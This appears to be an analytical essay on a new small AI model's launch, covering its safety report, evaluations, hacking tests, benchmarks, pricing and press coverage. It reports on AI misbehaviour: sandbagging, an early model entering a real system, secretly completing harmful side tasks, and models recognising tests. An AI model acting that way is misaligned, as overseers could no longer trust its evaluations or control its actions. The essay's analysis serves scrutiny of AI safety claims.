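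The Next Web explains that Anthropic raised the rating in August to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic did not claim that the incidents proved its models more dangerous, and the article quotes the Risk Report's statement that the company's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic had good reason to be less confident in its estimate. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British incident when it published the report. The post adds that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is inherently hard to detect.

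Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases like the first three. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered a real system. The incident had gone unnoticed for months, so a lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that a model behaves well.

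The main evidence about Haiku 5.5 itself is a comparison with Haiku 4.5. The Indian Express reports major improvements across all of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, with fewer instances of misaligned behaviour and less willingness to take part in misuse. Neither the newspaper nor Anthropic's hub summary gives scores for these evaluations. The baseline was already fairly good. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* described that model as substantially more aligned than its predecessor, with minor exceptions, and as comparing well on many measures with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic also reports that Haiku 5.5 rarely managed to carry out a harmful side task in secret, and succeeded much less often than Opus 5.5.

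Anthropic's account of Sonnet 5.5 gives an idea of how it gathers this kind of evidence. For one set of honesty measures, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying, flattery and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. It warns that the scores are most useful for comparing models, because the reviewer scores each behaviour even in sessions where it is unlikely to come up. "Fewer instances than Haiku 4.5" is also a relative result, and doesn't show how often Haiku 5.5 misbehaves in ordinary work.

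Evaluation awareness could affect even the relative result. Anthropic withheld some results for Haiku 4.5 because the model seemed to recognise the tests. According to the passage Willison quotes, one reason was that the tests were many similar variants of only three extreme scenarios, so a model that recognised one as a test would probably recognise the rest. If Haiku 5.5 is better at recognising tests than Haiku 4.5, some of its improvement may come from that, though the improvement is more believable if Anthropic used more varied and realistic scenarios this time. The hub summary of Haiku 5.5 doesn't mention evaluation awareness, so readers can't tell from it how much this affected the result.

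### Hacking

Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's hacking ability with the cyber safeguards switched off. In one test, the model tried to exploit known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. Help Net Security reports that it achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice, in four of 410 runs.

That is a success rate of about 1%. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, even if the runs were independent. A 1% rate is also less reassuring for a cheap model than for an expensive one, because an attacker who can check whether an exploit works can try again. A hundred independent runs would give about a 62% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easiest flaws, and up-to-date browsers should already have fixes for known ones.

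The gap between the models is much clearer in a second test, of multi-stage operations. Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. Long tasks magnify differences in reliability. If each challenge had ten equally hard steps and one mistake ended it, Haiku 5.5 would need to succeed at about 71% of steps to reach its score, Sonnet 5.5 at about 93% and Opus 5.5 at about 96%. Real challenges are less regular, but the example shows how a moderate gain in reliability could let a small model catch up quickly on such a test.

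Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. It also reports that the model did better than Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, a test of offensive skill, though it remained well below the other 5.5 models. Anthropic released Sonnet 5, its medium-sized model, in June, so its cheapest model took a little over three months to overtake Sonnet 5 on this test.

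Anthropic has given Haiku 5.5 stricter cyber safeguards than Haiku 4.5 had, but looser ones than its other recent models have. They allow more kinds of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's safeguards do, but still block techniques that attackers are more likely to use. CNA reports that Anthropic expects most everyday tasks to be unaffected. Looser safeguards are reasonable for a model that completes so few multi-stage operations, since defenders gain more from access and attackers have better tools elsewhere. The case for them will weaken if later versions of Haiku keep improving at this rate.

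### How Anthropic decides that a model has crossed a threshold

In his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed its judgement about hacking, or about biology. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 can't yet conduct cyber operations completely by itself while developing new attacks and adapting to stay in a system. But the model almost saturated one hacking test and solved 341 of the 869 tasks on ExploitGym, some of which are impossible. Mowshowitz admits that he doesn't know how to find the right answer.

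He worries most about gradual change. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and each time Anthropic can reasonably say that such a small improvement has not crossed the threshold. He doubts this method would catch the decisive step in advance. He has a similar concern about alignment, where Anthropic presents each new argument as a set of changes to the previous one. He likes the format, but fears the company will keep repeating an old argument after many small changes have undermined it.

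The threshold for AI research is more specific than the others because it is a number, a doubling. Applying it still requires judgement, and in the dispute over Mythos 5.2 people still disagree about how to measure the acceleration and how certain the measurement has to be. But the number lets outsiders identify what they disagree about. Mowshowitz could argue that Anthropic was wrong by comparing METR's estimate with the stated limit, a comparison he couldn't make for biology because no limit was stated.

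TheZvi's criticism doesn't extend to Anthropic's openness in general. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he praises the August edition for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

For now, the lack of a stated trigger has little effect on the weapons judgement for Haiku 5.5, because the model is much less capable than others that Anthropic has also placed below the CB-2 threshold. Once one of those stronger models crosses the threshold, being weaker than it will no longer show that a new Haiku is below the threshold, and Anthropic will have to say how much weaker a model must be to qualify.

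## Benchmarks, price and public response

Anthropic judges the catastrophic risks of Haiku 5.5 largely by its capability, so the model's benchmark scores matter for safety as well as for sales. Nearly all of the scores come from Anthropic. On these scores, Haiku 5.5 is far ahead of Haiku 4.5, ahead of GPT-6 Luna (the small model OpenAI released in September), and behind Sonnet 5.5.

### Capability scores

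The Turkish article *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi* (Webmasto, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's results on six tests. On OSWorld 2.1, in which a model operates a computer, Anthropic used only an offline subset of the tasks. GDPval-AA ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | Subject | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 |
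|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (offline subset) | Computer use | 15.7% | 72.4% | 48.9% | 83.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding as an agent | 0% | 39.2% | 16.4% | 70.6% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Coding | no score | 46.4% | 42.4% | 52.1% |
| Chartography (no tools) | Visual reasoning | 6.4% | 46.4% | 29.1% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Advanced reasoning | 18.7% | 57.4% | no score | 64.5% |
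| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Knowledge work | 735 | 1620 | 1437 | 1840 |

Newspapers disagree on two of these figures. The Indian Express reports that Haiku 5.5 scored 74% on OSWorld and 45.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. The Free Press Journal and Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Haiku 5.5」発表 API料金最大90％減、性能も向上* (2026) both give 72.4% for OSWorld, so 74% is probably an error. The lower exam score may be for a version of the test without tools.

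The Elo ratings can be converted to win rates. On the usual scale, a player rated d points above another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. If GDPval-AA uses that scale, Haiku 5.5's 183-point lead over Luna means its work would win about 74% of direct comparisons, and Sonnet 5.5 would beat Haiku 5.5 about 78% of the time.

Haiku 4.5 is a weak baseline by now. In *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, gives it 7 on a general index, where the median for models in its price class is 44. Haiku 4.5 can program, and Anthropic still advertises its 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, but it scored zero on the newer Terminal-Bench because that test is too hard for it. Luna is a better baseline for judging how good Haiku 5.5 is for its time. Haiku 5.5's lead over Luna ranges from four points on FrontierCode to 23.5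 on OSWorld.

Haiku 5.5 could complete more harmful computer tasks than Haiku 4.5 despite refusing more of them, because it is much better at using computers. The refusal rates, 82.6% for Haiku 5.5 and 58.9% for Haiku 4.5, don't measure ability, but OSWorld gives a rough idea of it. If the harmful tasks are about as hard as OSWorld's, and a model always tries its best when it doesn't refuse, Haiku 4.5 would complete about 6% of them (0.411 × 0.157) and Haiku 5.5 about 13% (0.174 × 0.724), or about twice as many.

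This is a crude estimate. If the harmful tasks were easy enough for both models to do, Haiku 4.5 would complete more of them, because it refuses less. Live products also have safeguards that Anthropic left out of the refusal test. But when a model's ability rises more than fourfold, a higher refusal rate alone doesn't show that it will do less harm.

### Effort settings

Haiku 5.5 runs at medium effort by default. Webmasto, citing the technology site VentureBeat, reports that the model scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench at the highest setting and about 20% at the default. For a customer who never changes the setting, Haiku's lead over Luna would shrink from 23 points to about four. This comparison may not be fair, depending on the effort setting at which Luna scored 16.4%.

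Anthropic showed that scores depend on effort by publishing results at different settings for three benchmarks, according to The Indian Express. Most of the coverage still repeats the 39.2% figure without giving the effort setting.

The software developer Simon Willison measured how much time and money the extra effort takes. He asks new models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 took seven seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At maximum effort, it took five minutes and nine seconds and cost 3.4 cents, which is about 44 times as long and 36 times as expensive. It drew a good bicycle frame at every setting above low. One drawing per setting is very little evidence about quality, but the times and costs suggest that customers can't get the best benchmark score and the fastest replies at once.

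### Price and the new tokenizer

Developers pay by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Haiku 5.5. For longer prompts, it charges $0.50 and $2.50. Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5 at any prompt length.

The saving is smaller than per-token prices suggest, because Haiku 5.5's new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, produces more tokens for the same text. The increase is about 30% according to Anthropic's documentation, while Willison found about 25% when he compared the two models on one long prompt. The increase varies with the text, so the two figures are compatible, but near the 100,000-token limit the difference can determine which price applies.

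For example, a long contract might come to 78,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5, with a summary of 1,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning tokens.

| Model and token count | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 78,000 | 1,000 | 8.3 cents | none |
| Haiku 5.5, 25% more tokens | 97,500 | 1,250 | 1.0 cent | 87.5% |
| Haiku 5.5, 30% more tokens | 101,400 | 1,300 | 5.4 cents | 35% |

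The prompt stays just under the limit with 25% more tokens but exceeds it with 30% more. The higher price then applies to the whole request, so the same job costs five times as much. Developers whose prompts came to roughly 75,000 to 100,000 tokens on the old model should therefore recount their tokens before switching.

Anthropic's figure of about 75% for the average saving already allows for the new tokenizer, as Mynavi News and The Free Press Journal report. About 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 were within 100,000 tokens. A simple average over requests would give a saving of 86% before the tokenizer (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%), but long requests make up a larger share of spending than of requests. If the tokenizer adds 30% to token counts, the 75% figure is right when short prompts account for about 77% of spending (1.3 × (0.77 × 0.1 + 0.23 × 0.5) ≈ 0.25), which is plausible. But the figure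 reflects how customers used Haiku 4.5, which could read at most 200,000 tokens at a time. Haiku 5.5 can read a million, and customers who start to send it much longer prompts will pay the higher price more often.

Willison mainly compares Haiku 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna, which has the same prices up to 100,000 tokens. Luna's prices rise only at 272,000 tokens, and then only to $0.20 and $0.75. Between 100,000 and 272,000 tokens, Haiku costs five times as much per token. Willison concludes that Haiku has the advantage for shorter prompts, given its higher reported scores, and that Luna looks like a much better deal for longer ones. List prices are only a rough guide, because the two companies' tokenizers may divide the same text differently.

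Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5 at the lower price. Sonnet succeeds 1.8 times as often on Terminal-Bench, so Haiku is cheaper per completed task if it uses less than about 11 times as many tokens per attempt as Sonnet (20 ÷ 1.8). This assumes that spotting failures costs nothing. The price of tokens matters much less for complex coding, where checking a wrong answer may take a programmer an hour, and Anthropic recommends the larger models for that work.

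Haiku's low price makes it cheap for developers to follow Anthropic's advice and add safeguards of their own. Adding 5,000 tokens of safety instructions to each of a million short requests would cost about $500, or roughly $50 if nearly all of them reuse a stored copy, for which Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price. Many firms could also afford to run a second copy of Haiku to check the first.

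The lower price also helps attackers. A thousand attempts, each with a 1,000-token request and a 2,000-token answer, cost about $1.10, compared with about $11 on Haiku 4.5. Neither amount is much of a barrier, so protection against people who keep trying has to come from the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

### What the coverage attended to

Most of the press treated the launch as business news. The Indian Express and CNA headlines mentioned Anthropic's planned IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. The Indian Express linked the release to "growing investor scrutiny" and presented the cheap model as a way to reach more customers. Mynavi News, Webmasto and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Its Fastest Model, At 75% Lower Cost* (2026) led with the price. The Free Press Journal argued that the price of each task determines what businesses can afford to automate,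 but also included a short section on the safeguards.

News reports often gave safety a few sentences based on Anthropic's own statements, and the reports don't always agree. ETV Bharat says Haiku 5.5 improved on Haiku 4.5 in "almost all" alignment checks, while The Indian Express says it improved in all of them. The difference matters because a single decline could be in the behaviour that most worries a particular customer.

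Help Net Security, which writes for security professionals, was the exception. It opened with the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws and spent most of its article on the safety results. It included unfavourable results such as the decline on weapons, which ETV Bharat, for example, left out.

Willison wrote about price, tokens and his pelican drawing test. He did not discuss the system card, though he had quoted from the Haiku 4.5 card a year earlier. He published the post on launch day, and checking a safety claim takes a developer much longer than the few minutes needed to test a price.

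### Outside tests

No outside group appears to have published safety tests of Haiku 5.5, whether on harmful requests, prompt injection or hacking. Its system card also seems to have had no public correction and no detailed expert review like TheZvi's of the Mythos 5.2 card.

One likely reason is that outside experts have limited time and spend it on the models that could do the most damage. This makes sense for catastrophic risk, but less so for everyday misuse and prompt injection, where the number of copies in use matters as well as the ability of each one, and Anthropic designed this model to run in very large numbers.

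The lack of reviews is not evidence that the card is accurate. Errors in a card can be hard to see from outside, and Anthropic found the wrong labels in its June card within two days. Errors may last longer in a card that few people study closely.

Customers' comments can't supply the missing evidence about misbehavior. The Free Press Journal quotes two software companies, Asana and Box, on the model's speed and performance, and Anthropic's customers have little reason to look for ways to make it misbehave.

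The claim about prompt injection would be the easiest safety claim to check. If Gray Swan added Haiku 5.5 to its public tracker, readers could compare the score with Anthropic's own 7.1%. A separate score for graphical computer use, the model's weak point, would be even more useful, because the model's much higher OSWorld score will encourage customers to use it for such work.

Artificial Analysis could provide a similar check on capability and cost. It found that Haiku 4.5 cost $0.53 and took 3.9 minutes per task on its index, against a median time of 12.2 minutes for comparable models. Measuring Haiku 5.5 the same way at each effort setting would include the reasoning tokens that price lists leave out, and would show how much of the 75% saving remains at the settings where the model scores best.
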